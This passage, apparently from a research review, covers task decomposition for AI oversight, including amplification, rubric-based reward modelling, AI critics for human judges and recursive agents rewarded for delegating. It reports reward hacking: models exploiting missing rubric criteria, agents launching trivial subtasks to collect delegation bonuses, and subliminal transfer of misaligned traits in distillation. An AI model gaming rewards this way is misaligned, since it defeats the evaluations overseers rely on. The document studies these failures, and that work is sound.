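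Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, found that the input a model receives during training affects the kind of rule it learns. They trained small networks to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. One network received only the current subproblem, and another received all the working so far. Both were nearly perfect when the working was no longer than the training limit. When it was one and a half to two times that limit, the network that received only the subproblem scored 99.6% and the other scored 14.2%.

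The network with the unrestricted view had learned shortcuts. In one test, the researchers arranged the training examples so that a number from deep inside the working always equalled the final answer, and the network learned to copy that number. When they removed the coincidence, it still copied the number in 92.7% of cases and was right in only 7.0%. The network with the restricted view, which had no access to the number, scored 87.3%.

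Let x be everything written so far and Π(x) the part that the model can read. The model can then only compute some function g(Π(x)). If g gives the right result for every Π(x) in the training data, it also gives the right result inside any new task that reuses those subproblems, however long or deep the task is.

H' has a restricted view of this kind, since it receives the question and the subanswers but not the whole context. This should help when a familiar question comes up inside an unfamiliar task. But Yang, Li and colleagues say that their guarantee doesn't extend to new subproblems. Unlike arithmetic subproblems, questions about transit systems rarely recur exactly, so the guarantee probably covers much less of the work amplification is meant for.

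An unfamiliar split can also lead X to answer badly, because X is reliable only if its training included the sort of subquestion that H' asks. Christiano and colleagues chose their training questions so that every possible subquestion would come up reasonably often. They note that for real tasks the designer would have to construct such a set, which is harder when a learned model chooses the subquestions and nobody knows in advance what it will ask.

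H' can also receive subanswers unlike any that a person has seen. New transcripts deal with these as long as people keep making them, because they record how people react to X's current answers. If people stop and X keeps changing, H' has to extrapolate. New transcripts also help only when H notices that something is wrong. The 2018 algorithm could check whether two points were neighbours, but a planner who reads a plausible estimate of tunnelling costs may have no way to check it, and H' would learn to accept the estimate as the planner did.

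### What distillation discards

Because X trains only on questions and final answers, the decomposition is, as Christiano and colleagues put it, "discarded as an artifact of training". X sometimes learns a better method. In the shuffle above, place 1 leads back to itself after five shuffles, so 13 shuffles have the same effect on it as three. If X learned to use such cycles, it could answer σ¹³(1) without computing the sixth power.

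The other route can also be worse. If the cheaper transit design won almost every comparison in the training data, X could match nearly all the answers from H' by choosing the cheaper design, without learning anything about riders. It would then give the wrong answer when a cheap design served riders terribly. Yang, Li and colleagues did not study distillation, but their networks made this kind of mistake. They also prove that a model can fit complete examples perfectly and still fail on a subproblem given to it alone. Amplification offers some protection because X also trains on the subquestions, but nothing forces X's answer to the whole question to agree with its answers to the parts.

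Developers can test for agreement by putting a question to X directly, then having H' split the same question and combine X's answers to the pieces. If the two results differ, at least one is wrong. Developers can also keep using H' with X after training. On the toy problems, the two together were always more accurate than X alone, though each answer took several calls. With H' in place, people could read the top-level split, but they would have no record of how X reached each subanswer.

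### When a stronger model writes the examples

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store a long text outside the model, which writes code to inspect it, cut it up and call a language model on the pieces. They trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, to do this by imitating 1,000 selected runs of a much larger one, Qwen3-Coder-480B. In those runs the large model chose the splits but the small model answered the subquestions, so the examples showed splits made for the solver that would be used.

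Training on only 1,000 examples improved the small model's scores by a median of 28.3% across four kinds of task unrelated to those examples, and made its runs more than three times faster. Not all of this gain is evidence of better splitting, because the model also learned to use the programming environment and made fewer mistakes there.

Human advice about splitting still helped a stronger model, GPT-5.2. On a set of long reasoning problems, it scored 38.7% when it answered directly, 50.6% when it chose its own splits and 65.6% when the researchers' instructions included hints about how to split. On the maths problems in that set, it scored 26.0% when it answered directly, 5.6% with its own splits and 32.0% with the hints.

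*JHiMA-WebRL* uses imitation on a larger scale. GPT-5.2-Codex wrote 76,396 splits of tasks that people or AI agents had carried out on computers, phones and websites. Each split was an ordered list of up to five subtasks, averaging 2.56. A 7-billion-parameter model learned to write such lists, and a second model of the same size learned to carry them out. The researchers then trained both models further by rewarding completed tasks.

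The finished pair completed 37.2% of 154 web tasks, against 24.0% for a single 32-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained with rewards on the same tasks. The decomposer added only about two percentage points, or three tasks, since a single 7-billion-parameter model trained with rewards and no decomposer scored between 34.9% and 35.2%. The pair trained by imitation alone scored 35.1%. The researchers acknowledge that a two-point difference could reflect variation between runs.

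They also did not test a single model trained by imitation alone. Published scores for one such model, ScaleCUA-7B, range from 23.9% to 37.7% depending on the test setup. That range is too wide to show whether learning the teacher's splits helped.

Using a model to write the examples solves the labour problem, since few developers could pay people to write 76,000 splits, but it also changes what the examples contain. GPT-5.2-Codex saw every action and screenshot from the finished task before describing the steps, while its student has to guess them from only the instruction and the first screenshot. The student also writes its whole list of subtasks before any work begins, so it never learns how to react when a subanswer comes back wrong, as H' did from transcripts.

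No person checked the quality of the teacher's splits. People influenced them only indirectly, through the prompt (which included an instruction to omit minor steps such as scrolling) and through some of the recorded tasks. If the teacher regularly omits something, the student probably will too. Yang, Guo and colleagues point out that human designers can add steps to catch known weaknesses of language models, such as a second check of an answer, and that some models may fail to identify those weaknesses. A teacher that fails to identify a weakness is unlikely to include the extra step in its examples.

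Some developers use the teacher's examples only as a starting point. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) first trains a small model to copy how a larger one breaks claims into checkable parts, which teaches it the output format and basic splitting. It then uses rewards to improve the small model. The student may then unlearn the teacher's mistakes, if the rewards can detect them.

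*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up its teacher's preferences or misaligned behaviour even after developers have filtered every sign of these traits from the training data. This happens when both models start from the same base parameters, because a small enough training step on any of the teacher's outputs then moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) warns of the same risk for students that imitate an agent's recorded actions, which is how many learned decomposers are trained.

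*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that researchers do not observe the effect when the teacher and student come from different base models. *JHiMA-WebRL* should therefore avoid it, because its teacher came from OpenAI and its student from Alibaba's Qwen family. A laboratory that used its own model to write splits for another model built on the same base would be at risk of the effect. Amplification makes this tempting, because the most convenient source of examples for the next H' is often the system the laboratory has just trained.

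## Splitting an evaluation into criteria

If a person in an amplification scheme forgets to ask about something, the answer suffers, but nothing searches for ways to exploit the omission. An omission can do more damage in recursive reward modelling, because a new agent trains against the evaluation and can learn to exploit it. Leike and colleagues therefore require an exhaustive split, which covers every aspect of the outcome that matters.

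### What a missing criterion does

A weighted sum makes the problem concrete. Suppose that the user's real opinion of a novel y is

U(y) = w₁s₁(y) + w₂s₂(y) + … + w_K s_K(y),

where s_k(y) is the novel's score on criterion k and w_k is the weight of that criterion. A list of criteria like this is a rubric, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) uses the same sum to turn a rubric into a reward. If the split leaves out criterion m, the agent trains on

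R(y) = U(y) − w_m s_m(y).

Say that the user cares equally about plot, characters, prose and originality, but the split omits originality. Two novels get these scores out of 10:

| | Plot | Characters | Prose | Originality | Average of all four | Average without originality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel A | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7.25 | 7.0 |
| Novel B | 8 | 8 | 9 | 1 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

The user prefers novel A, but training pushes the agent towards novel B, which takes its plot and characters from another author's book. This happens whenever the worse novel's lead on the listed criteria is smaller than its loss on the missing one. Here B's weighted lead is 1 point, and it loses 1.75 points on the missing criterion.

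The same rubric might work well for judging a writing competition. People who write good plots and characters also tend to be original, so the three listed scores are some evidence of originality. Training can break that connection, because the agent looks for whatever raises the listed scores, and copying is an easy way to raise them. A rubric that has worked well for grading people's work may therefore be unsafe to train on.

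Listing every criterion isn't always enough either. If the user considers plagiarism disqualifying, averaging the scores misrepresents their opinion, since a copied masterpiece with scores of 10, 10, 10 and 1 averages 7.75 and beats novel A. Some criteria have to work as vetoes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) moves in this direction by having a language model merge 20 to 30 small criteria into two to five broad ones. An answer passes or fails each broad criterion as a whole.

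Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found signs of the missing-criterion problem in real training. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on medical and science questions, each with its own rubric. A verifier model decided which criteria each answer met. With a weak verifier, many of the gains were false. Three stronger models checked the medical criteria that the verifier had newly begun to credit, and the share that all three rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong verifier, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

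Even when the model was trained with the strong verifier, judge models that used the rubrics preferred its answers, while judge models without rubrics preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less factually correct, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect this is because most of the gains came on criteria that reward an answer for mentioning something. A longer answer can meet more of these criteria, but each extra claim could be wrong. Their evidence is correlational, and the judges without rubrics could be mistaken. On HealthBench, a separate medical test with human-written rubrics, the model trained with the strong verifier kept improving until the end of training.

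*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measures reward hacking by having the training judge and a stronger judge grade the same answers. Because both use the same criteria, their disagreements can reveal a misapplied criterion but not a missing one.

### A proposer and a critic

Leike and colleagues suggest automating the split by having agent A₂ propose criteria and agent A₁ criticise them. For the novel, A₂ might propose plot, characters and prose, and A₁ might object that no criterion covers whether the story is copied. If the user agrees that this matters, it is added as a criterion.

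Leike and colleagues don't spell out how to train A₁. If the user rewards it for each objection the user accepts, it will learn to raise many objections, including trivial ones that sound important. Developers could get a more reliable training signal by deleting a criterion from an expert's rubric and rewarding A₁ for naming it. However, A₁ would then practise only on omissions that experts already know how to avoid.

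A critic may also detect a problem but fail to describe it. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to say whether a summary was flawed and to explain the flaw. Their measurements suggest that the models detected some flaws they did not explain, with no clear sign that this gap closed as models grew.

Better training might close that gap, but it won't reveal an omission that neither agent understands. Leike and colleagues give the example of introducing a new gene into an ecosystem, which is hard to evaluate because its effects take time to appear. If nobody suspects that the gene could spread to a second species, A₂ won't list that risk and A₁ won't object. Ideally the user would hear every valid objection before accepting a split, but A₁ can raise only those it can think of.

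For the same reason, it is hard to know when to stop. When A₁ runs out of objections, the user can't tell whether the split is complete or A₁ has reached the limit of its ability.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RubricArmor*, built something close to this arrangement. One round goes like this:

1. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion in the current rubric but has a serious defect.
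2. A verifier checks that the answer really does get full marks, and a separate judge confirms the defect.
3. A repairer revises the rubric to catch the defect.
4. The revision stands if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer approves the new criteria.

In one example, the task is to name the capital of France. The attacker answers Paris but places it in Asia, and the original rubric checks only the city's name. The process ends after seven rounds, or after three consecutive rounds without an accepted revision.

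The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of paired answers in which one answer was known to be better. Rubrics that a model wrote in one pass gave the better answer the higher score 70.1% of the time, and the repaired rubrics did so 77.1% of the time. Most of the gain depended on writing out the bad answers, since accuracy reached only 71.7% when the system looked for weaknesses without writing answers to demonstrate them. That version is closer to the critic that Leike and colleagues describe, which only names what is missing. Their proposal would probably work better if A₁ also had to write a bad novel that meets the current criteria.

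The same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, was used for every role except the verifier. If it can't identify something as a defect, the attacker is unlikely to use it and the judge is unlikely to confirm it. The three-round rule saves computation, but three failed attacks in a row show only that this attacker has stopped succeeding.

### Model-written and expert-written rubrics

Most systems use a simpler procedure, in which a model reads the task and writes the whole rubric. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, compared such rubrics with expert ones on 1,147 pairs of answers. The experts wrote between two and ten yes-or-no criteria for each task without seeing the answers. Judge models then chose the better answer using no rubric, a rubric they had written themselves or the experts' rubric. These are the percentages of correct choices for four of the seven judges:

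| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Experts' rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

Across all seven, the experts' rubrics added 22 to 28 percentage points. More computation did not close the gap. With Gemini 3 Flash, accuracy stayed at around 57% when up to 32 rubrics were sampled, but rose to 75.4% with two of the experts' criteria.

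Depending on the method, the model-written rubrics included 26% to 54% of the experts' criteria, and 54% to 76% of the model-written criteria matched nothing on the experts' list. In one task, a user asks for Java code that converts SQL queries to Mongo and handles "all the cases", which isn't possible. The experts' rubric requires the answer to admit this and to say which cases it covers. The model's rubric requires particular libraries and a complete converter. The judge using the model's rubric therefore rejected the honest answer and accepted one that falsely claimed to handle every case.

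The gap is this large partly because the researchers deliberately kept difficult pairs, including many in which the worse answer was longer, better formatted or more confident. These pairs caused some judges without a rubric to do worse than chance. The gap would probably be smaller on ordinary pairs. But training also steers an agent towards bad answers that look good, so the difficult pairs may be the more relevant test.

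*RUBAS* (2026) reports closer agreement on rubrics for the safety of AI agents. On 200 tasks, rubrics from three models produced scoring patterns broadly similar to those from a reference rubric, though the reference was generally stricter. People had revised the reference rubric rather than written it independently, which makes agreement more likely.

Newer models also seem to miss fewer criteria. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on four tasks in legal and business due diligence, the checks that a company makes before a deal. Senior practitioners had written between 58 and 73 criteria for each task. When the model wrote a rubric in one go, it covered 78% of these criteria on average. The researchers then combined several kinds of search, including one that went through the contracts provision by provision, one that followed each name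 across the documents, and one that started from individual facts. The combined list covered about 87%. In tests of the method, each new kind of search added between 6 and 10 percentage points, while generating more criteria with the existing searches added at most 1.5 points.

The combined lists had between 336 and 478 criteria. When the system chose the best 60 without seeing the experts' rubric, coverage fell to 35%, although a well-chosen 60 could have kept everything the full list covered. The ranking method was crude because it favoured criteria that resembled many others, and a better method might do much better. Keeping the whole list would not solve the problem, because each of 400 equally weighted criteria counts for only 0.25% of the score, so an agent could fail an essential one and still score almost the same.

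These results also suggest that a second opinion from the same model adds less than an independent one would. On two of the tasks, the single rubric missed 17.1% of the experts' criteria and the combined searches missed 10.5%. If their misses had been independent, the two together would have missed about 1.8%. They missed 6.6%, nearly four times as much, so they often missed the same criteria. A proposer and critic built on one model might likewise agree that a split is complete because both overlook the same gap. The sample is small, and GPT-5.6 Sol itself decided which criteria matched; no human checked its decisions.

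### Training the rubric writer

A fixed rubric also becomes less useful as the agent improves, because more of its answers meet every criterion. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains the rubric writer alongside the policy, the model that answers the questions. The two share one base model, with a small set of separately trained weights for each role.

For each question, the policy writes several answers and the rubric writer several rubrics. A judge model decides whether each answer meets each criterion. An answer's score on a rubric is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the highest total it could have earned. (Criteria for bad properties have negative weights.) The policy's reward for an answer is its average score over all the rubrics. The rubric writer's reward has four equal parts:

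- how widely the answers' scores on the rubric are spread
- how different its criteria are from one another
- how closely it resembles a reference rubric prepared in advance
- how much the policy's answers improve, according to the reference rubric, when the policy revises them using the new one.

The researchers also tried a version without reference rubrics, which drops the third part and measures improvement with the new rubric itself. The scores below are the percentages of the available marks that Qwen3-4B earned on two medical tests. The training questions came from the same collection as HealthBench Hard.

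| Training | HealthBench Hard | RaR-Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 56.0 |
| Imitation of another model's answers | 23.8 | 45.7 |
| Imitation, then fixed reference rubrics | 27.8 | 42.2 |
| Imitation, then EvoRubrics | 36.6 | 60.5 |
| Imitation, then EvoRubrics without references | 34.0 | 41.7 |

On HealthBench Hard, the version without references did almost as well as the full one. On RaR-Medicine it scored 14 points below the untrained model, although most of that drop came from the earlier imitation stage. The full version more than reversed the drop, so the reference rubrics seem to matter most for questions unlike those in training. The researchers ran each experiment only once and used the same judge model for training and testing. They also warn that a policy and a rubric writer built on the same model may amplify each other's biases.

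The reward for spread does little to encourage the rubric writer to find missing criteria. If every answer has the same flaw, a criterion that catches it lowers all the scores equally and adds nothing to the spread. The rubric writer could learn such a criterion only from the reference rubrics, and only if they include it. On the RubricBench pairs, training raised the 4-billion-parameter rubric writer's accuracy from 48.9% to 51.9%, which is still close to chance.

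Several research groups now train rubrics and policies together. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) compares its own method with three others of this kind. Such methods can keep the criteria challenging as the policy improves, but the criteria may still not be exhaustive.

### When designers fix the list

Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, take the opposite approach. Designers write a list of subtasks for each kind of task, give each a weight, and keep both fixed throughout training. The model grades its own work on each subtask from 1 to 5, but the reward comes from the environment, such as a simulator that awards partial credit. The grades only divide up that reward. If R is the reward and g_k is the grade on subtask k, then subtask k receives

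r_k = R × (g_k − 1) / Σ_j (g_j − 1).

Suppose two attempts at a simulated science experiment both earn a reward of 0.4. In the first, the agent fails to gather the right materials but interprets its results well, so it gets a grade of 1 for gathering and 5 for interpreting. In the second, the agent gathers the right materials but misreads the results, so its grades are 5 and 1. Ordinary training gives both attempts identical credit. This method splits the first attempt's reward into shares of 0 and 0.4, and the second's into 0.4 and 0. The average share for each criterion is 0.2, so the second attempt gets positive credit for gathering and negative credit for interpreting.

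The shares always add up to R, which is meant to stop the model from inflating its own reward. But when the weights are unequal, the grades can still affect the total credit. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, a reward of 0.4 contributes 0.28 if the model assigns it all to the heavier subtask and 0.12 if it assigns it all to the lighter one.

The method scored 11.5 points higher than ordinary training in the science simulator and 9.8 points higher in a simple navigation game. It made no clear difference to question answering or long research reports. Terzolo and colleagues attribute this to those tasks having fewer steps and less varied subtasks.

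A missing subtask is also less dangerous here than a missing criterion in a rubric. It can send credit to the wrong steps, but the environment still measures how good the attempt was. Recursive reward modelling is for tasks that no environment can score. The research reports come closest to such tasks, and their reward already came partly from a rubric, so any gaps in the rubric carried over to the method.

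### Critiques for human judges

In the original proposal a person still makes the final judgement, so a critic has to improve that person's decisions. Saunders and colleagues provided early evidence that it can. They trained a model on human-written critiques and had people look for flaws in summaries, alone or with eight of the model's critiques. People with the critiques found about 50% more flaws. The biggest increase was in coverage flaws, where the summary had left something out.

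People may have accepted bad critiques, so the researchers also asked some writers to plant a hard-to-spot flaw in a summary. Other people found the planted flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with help, so even with help they missed more than half of the flaws. The writers considered 71% of the assisted critiques valid, compared with 73% of the unassisted ones, so help did not noticeably lower the critiques' quality. The study measured how many flaws people found, not how well they chose between answers. The researchers had first tried a comparison task but found it harder to work with.

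Jain and colleagues measured the accuracy of the final judgement. Their assistant breaks a sentence into factual claims, searches for evidence on each and gives a verdict. Using 280 sentences about which the assistant was unsure, they tested different ways of showing people this work. When the assistant was right, people who saw only its search results and selected quotations were correct 79.3% of the time, against 71.3% for people working alone. When it was wrong, the evidence made no significant difference (64.0% against 61.5%). Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to about 85% when it was right but significantly lowered it when it was wrong. Showing people two opposing arguments, as in a debate, had no significant effect in either case.

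The AI alone judged 87.7% of all the sentences correctly. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when people judged the sentences the AI was unsure of, and to 91.3% when those people also had the evidence. But after the raters had more practice, the evidence no longer helped them, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate than they were without help.

This suggests that a critic of novels should point to two matching passages in different books instead of saying that the novel is unoriginal. The user can check the passages but would mostly have to take a verdict on trust. For some omissions, such as the failure to consider a risk, there is no passage to point to, so the critic has to rely on argument.

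Shi and colleagues, who found that people with AI help corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes, also recorded how people used the help. When the AI offered three answers and its top answer was wrong but another was right, people who picked one of the three chose the right one only 11% of the time on a test of detecting lies and 16% on a test about values. When the AI split questions about different cultures into subtasks, it filled in 96% of the subtasks itself, and all of them in 86.5% of sessions, so people were mostly reviewing its answers.

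Both methods raised accuracy by more than 30 percentage points on questions about bias and fairness. But when people had to recognise unsafe plans by AI agents, accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with the three answers and 84.9% with the subtasks.

Neither study tested whether people notice when a model's list of criteria is incomplete. A tidy list may make them less likely to notice, because it gives them plenty to check and no reason to look beyond it. A simple precaution is to have people write down their own criteria before they see the model's. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied less on an AI if they had to make an initial decision before seeing its advice. Writing criteria first would take more of the user's time, but perhaps not much, since most of the experts' rubrics in RubricBench had only four to six criteria.

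## Training a model to split tasks by rewarding results

A decomposer that learns by imitation is limited by the splits it copies. Developers can instead let a model try its own splits and reward it for the ones that work. They can do this without knowing in advance how to split the task well, as long as someone can tell whether the result is good.

### Recursion without training

Some models can already delegate work to other models when a prompt tells them how. For example, the recursive language models that Zhang and colleagues proposed in December 2025 write code to divide up a long text. Apart from some small training experiments, the researchers used existing models, and they capped the recursion depth. At depth 0 the model can write code but can't call another model. At depth 1 it can call other models, and at depths 2 and 3 those models can also write code and make calls.

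These are GPT-5's scores out of 100 on four kinds of task, with the smaller GPT-5-mini answering most of the calls:

| | Questions about code | Research in 1,000 documents | Labelling and counting entries | Finding pairs of entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Depth 0 | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Depth 1 | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Depth 2 | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
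| Depth 3 | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On the first two tasks, most of the gain came from the code rather than delegation. The 1,000 documents contained at least 6 million tokens, far more than GPT-5 could read, and searching them with code was enough to reach 88%. Delegation helped more on the last two tasks, where the answer depends on nearly every line. Code can search a list of questions for keywords, but a model has to read each question to tell what kind of answer it requires.

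Qwen3-Coder, a weaker model, gained much less from depth. Going from depth 1 to depth 3 raised its score on document research from 44.7 to 68.7, but lowered it from 48.0 to 32.0 on counting and from 56.0 to 44.0 on code. Qwen3-Coder often made syntax errors, and at greater depths the models it called made them too. It also made thousands of calls for basic tasks unless it was told not to make too many.

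Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, found similar problems when he tried to reproduce the method with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2. On the counting task, DeepSeek scored 42.1% at depth 1 and 33.7% at depth 2. Kimi K2 scored 86.6% alone, 60.0% at depth 1 and 55.0% at depth 2. Working alone, both models found a number hidden in a long text every time. DeepSeek's success rate on this task fell to 85% at depth 1 and 70% at depth 2, while its average time rose from 3.6 to 344.5 seconds.

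Some of the failures in the logs were strange. When asked for the "magic numbers" mentioned in a text, DeepSeek ignored the text and listed the magic numbers of nuclear physics. Kimi K2 sometimes returned a line of Python instead of an answer. In another run, DeepSeek spent over 12 minutes on a simple comparison, making new calls to check answers it already had.

The accuracy figures deserve less weight than the logs. Wang ran 20 questions once in each condition, so DeepSeek's drop from 42.1% to 33.7% is a difference of less than two questions. His counting texts had at most 65,536 tokens, half the length of the originals, so there was less to gain from splitting them. DeepSeek's score of 0% when it worked alone is also misleading, because it found the answers but wrote them in the wrong format. Still, the redundant calls are hard to dismiss, because Zhang and colleagues had also seen them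 in Qwen3-Coder.

A better prompt can help a model split tasks. Zhang and colleagues found that showing GPT-5 a few worked examples improved its first attempt at a split and its final score, even when the examples came from unrelated tasks. But a prompt can't cover every case. In a small experiment, they also used rewards to train a 4-billion-parameter model to find two repeated passages in texts of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens. Afterwards, the model also did better on texts of up to a million tokens with eight such passages.

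### A reward for every agent in the tree

Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) made rewards the main method in *Recursive Agent Optimization*. Their approach, RAO, trains a single model to act as every agent in the tree. Each agent works by writing code and can call a function that launches a copy of the model on a subtask. The agent decides how many copies to launch, what to ask them, whether to run them at once or one after another, and how to use their answers. The copies can also launch copies of their own.

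Call the copies that an agent launches directly its children. The agent's reward is

R = s + λ × (the average success of its children),

where s is the agent's own success, from 0 to 1, and λ sets the size of the bonus for delegating well. Suppose that λ is 0.4 and an agent completes its task after launching three children, two of which succeed. Its reward is 1 + 0.4 × 2/3, or about 1.27. With the same children but a failed task, it would get 0.27. If it had completed the task alone, it would get 1.

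The model attempts each root task eight times, and RAO adjusts each agent's reward by subtracting the average reward of the root agents in the other seven attempts. If that average is 0.5, an agent with a reward of 1.27 ends up at +0.77, which makes its choices more likely. A child that failed and launched no other agents ends up at −0.5, which makes its choices less likely. A child's choices can therefore become more likely even if the root task fails, or less likely even if the root task succeeds.

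RAO also gives each level of the tree the same total weight, because otherwise large trees would mostly train the model to do small subtasks. If a root agent launches four children and each of those launches five more, 20 of the 25 agents are at the bottom. With equal weighting, the root counts for as much as all 20 together.

The researchers tested both features on a crafting game. The full method succeeded on 89% of test tasks. The success rate fell to 75% without the equal weighting, to 79% when every agent received the root agent's reward instead of its own, and to 61% with both changes.

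A calculation by Liu, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *Explorer-Zero*, helps to explain why separate rewards matter. Suppose that a model succeeds at a task with probability p and makes G attempts, each of which earns 0 or 1. Training learns nothing if all the attempts earn the same reward, which happens with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

For a task that the model completes 5% of the time, eight attempts all get the same reward about 66% of the time, so two-thirds of the work on that task is wasted. Rewards for subtasks reduce the waste, because attempts that all fail can still differ in how much they got done.

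### What RAO learned

In the crafting game TextCraft-Synth, an agent has to make an item from a recipe whose ingredients often have recipes of their own. Gandhi and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on tasks with four to six levels of recipes and tested it on tasks with seven to nine. It completed 88% of the harder tasks, while a single agent given the same training tasks completed 20%.

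The single agent could read 256,000 tokens, which was enough for every task, so a lack of memory didn't cause the gap. Even with 25 tries at each hard task, it solved only 48% of them. The tree of agents was also faster, because many of the copies worked in parallel. On hard tasks that both systems completed, it took 73 seconds and the single agent took 180.

This is an impressive result, but crafting suits delegation unusually well. The recipe already lists the subtasks, and the prompt includes a strong recommendation to delegate intermediate ingredients. The model had to learn when to launch a copy of itself and how to coordinate the results, but it rarely had to work out the subtasks. Each subtask was also a smaller version of the original task, which probably helped the model handle deeper recipes, much as Yang and colleagues found that networks trained on isolated arithmetic subproblems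 could handle longer expressions.

DeepDive, a set of research questions, is a harder test. One question describes a legend about a ruler without naming him and asks when a film of the legend came out, so the agent has to identify the ruler before it can look for the film. On a test of only 50 questions, the recursive agent answered 20 correctly (40%) and the single agent 12 (24%).

The recursive agent answered more questions, but on those that both systems answered, it took about 18 times as long as the single agent (233 seconds on average, compared with 13) and used 28 times as many tokens. Most of its subtasks had to wait for an earlier answer, and only 1.6% of its delegations ran at the same time as others, compared with 83.9% in the crafting game.

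Gandhi and colleagues argue that the model learned to fit its delegation to the task. On DeepDive, its trees were about four levels deep for questions that only it could answer, and 2.9 for questions that the single agent also answered. But the single agent needed only about five steps for those shared questions, so nearly three levels of delegation looks like far too many. RAO's reward doesn't penalize the use of time or tokens, so training did little to discourage extra subtasks that did no harm.

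In two other tests, delegation helped more on the harder task. The researchers gave a 30-billion-parameter model transcripts of role-playing games, which were too long for one agent to read during training. The recursive version averaged 0.320 out of 1 and the single agent 0.203. For a while, the recursive model learned to print the whole transcript into its working memory, which left no room for reasoning, but further training corrected this. On a much easier task, finding the one email that answers a question, recursion sped up early training but made no difference by the end.

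### Paying a model to delegate

In the crafting and DeepDive runs, λ was zero, so the agents earned nothing extra for delegating. They learned to split tasks only because good splits helped them succeed. This works if the model already delegates sometimes. A model that never tries delegation can't discover that it helps, so developers may add a bonus for delegating, as Gandhi and colleagues did with λ = 0.4 for the transcripts. But a model can learn to collect the bonus without splitting the task sensibly.

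The researchers showed how this happens by changing one detail in the crafting game. Instead of rewarding the share of children that succeeded, they rewarded the number:

R = s + 0.4 × (the number of successful children).

An agent can now earn 4 points by launching ten copies on trivial subtasks, even if it fails its own task, while an agent that does the task alone earns 1. The model therefore launched more and more copies on easy, unnecessary subtasks. Each training step took longer, and after about 40 steps the model's success rate collapsed. Training stayed stable when the researchers rewarded the share instead.

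Rewarding the share still leaves some incentive to create trivial subtasks. An agent that could earn 1 by working alone can earn 1.4 by first giving one copy a trivial subtask. A second trivial subtask adds nothing, which limits the damage, but the bonus still favours easy subtasks over useful ones. The comparison lasted only 50 training steps, so a slower form of gaming might not have had time to appear.

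Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, faced the same problem on a larger scale. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a main agent that learns to divide work among up to 100 subagents. Moonshot trains only the main agent and runs the subagents on fixed, earlier versions of the model, to separate the effects of a bad split from those of a badly done subtask.

At first, the main agent tended to do everything itself, which Moonshot calls "serial collapse". A bonus for launching subagents counters this, but it can encourage "spurious parallelism", where the main agent launches many subagents without dividing the work meaningfully. Moonshot therefore added a second bonus for subtasks that the subagents complete. This bonus has the same weakness as RAO's, because the main agent can earn it by assigning trivial subtasks. But Moonshot shrinks both bonuses to zero during training, until only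 success on the whole task counts. This is probably better than looking for a bonus that can't be gamed, though it relies on later training to undo any bad habits the agent learned from the bonuses.

Moonshot also changed how it counts the main agent's work. At each stage, it adds the main agent's steps to those of the slowest subagent. If the main agent takes one step and its three subagents take 10, 12 and 30, the stage counts as 31 steps. Splitting the longest job into two jobs of 15 steps, each with its own subagent, would reduce the count to 16. Launching ten more subagents on useless two-step tasks would leave it at 31, so under this measure useless subagents neither help nor hurt the main agent.

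The trained system scored 79.0% on searches that required collecting many items, compared with 72.8% for a single agent, on a measure that penalises both missing and wrong items. The trained system was also up to 4.5 times faster. Outsiders can't easily check which part of the training led to these gains. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), Moonshot has published enough to show that the main agent learned to delegate, but others would need more detail to reproduce the training.

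Liu and colleagues also reward a model for subtasks, but their model sets tasks for another model to practise on instead of delegating its own. This model, the proposer, explores a simulated environment such as a household or a set of phone apps. It carries out a task of its own choosing and saves the state of the environment after each subtask. A second model then attempts the same task. Its reward is 1 if it succeeds, and otherwise the share of the saved states it reached. Adding the subtasks raised the second model's success rate by 14 to 19 percentage points in all three environments tested.

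The proposer earns a fixed bonus for every subtask it declares, which could encourage it to add unnecessary ones. Liu and colleagues discard tasks in which two subtasks have nearly the same description and the same effect. They also traced which of the proposer's actions contributed to the final result in the phone apps. During training, the average number of subtasks rose from about 0.8 to 2.3, yet a larger share of the actions contributed than when they trained a proposer without subtasks. The proposer didn't pad its tasks, perhaps because it has to carry out every subtask it declares, whereas RAO's agents could leave that work to their child agents.

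### Scoring subtasks that the model invents

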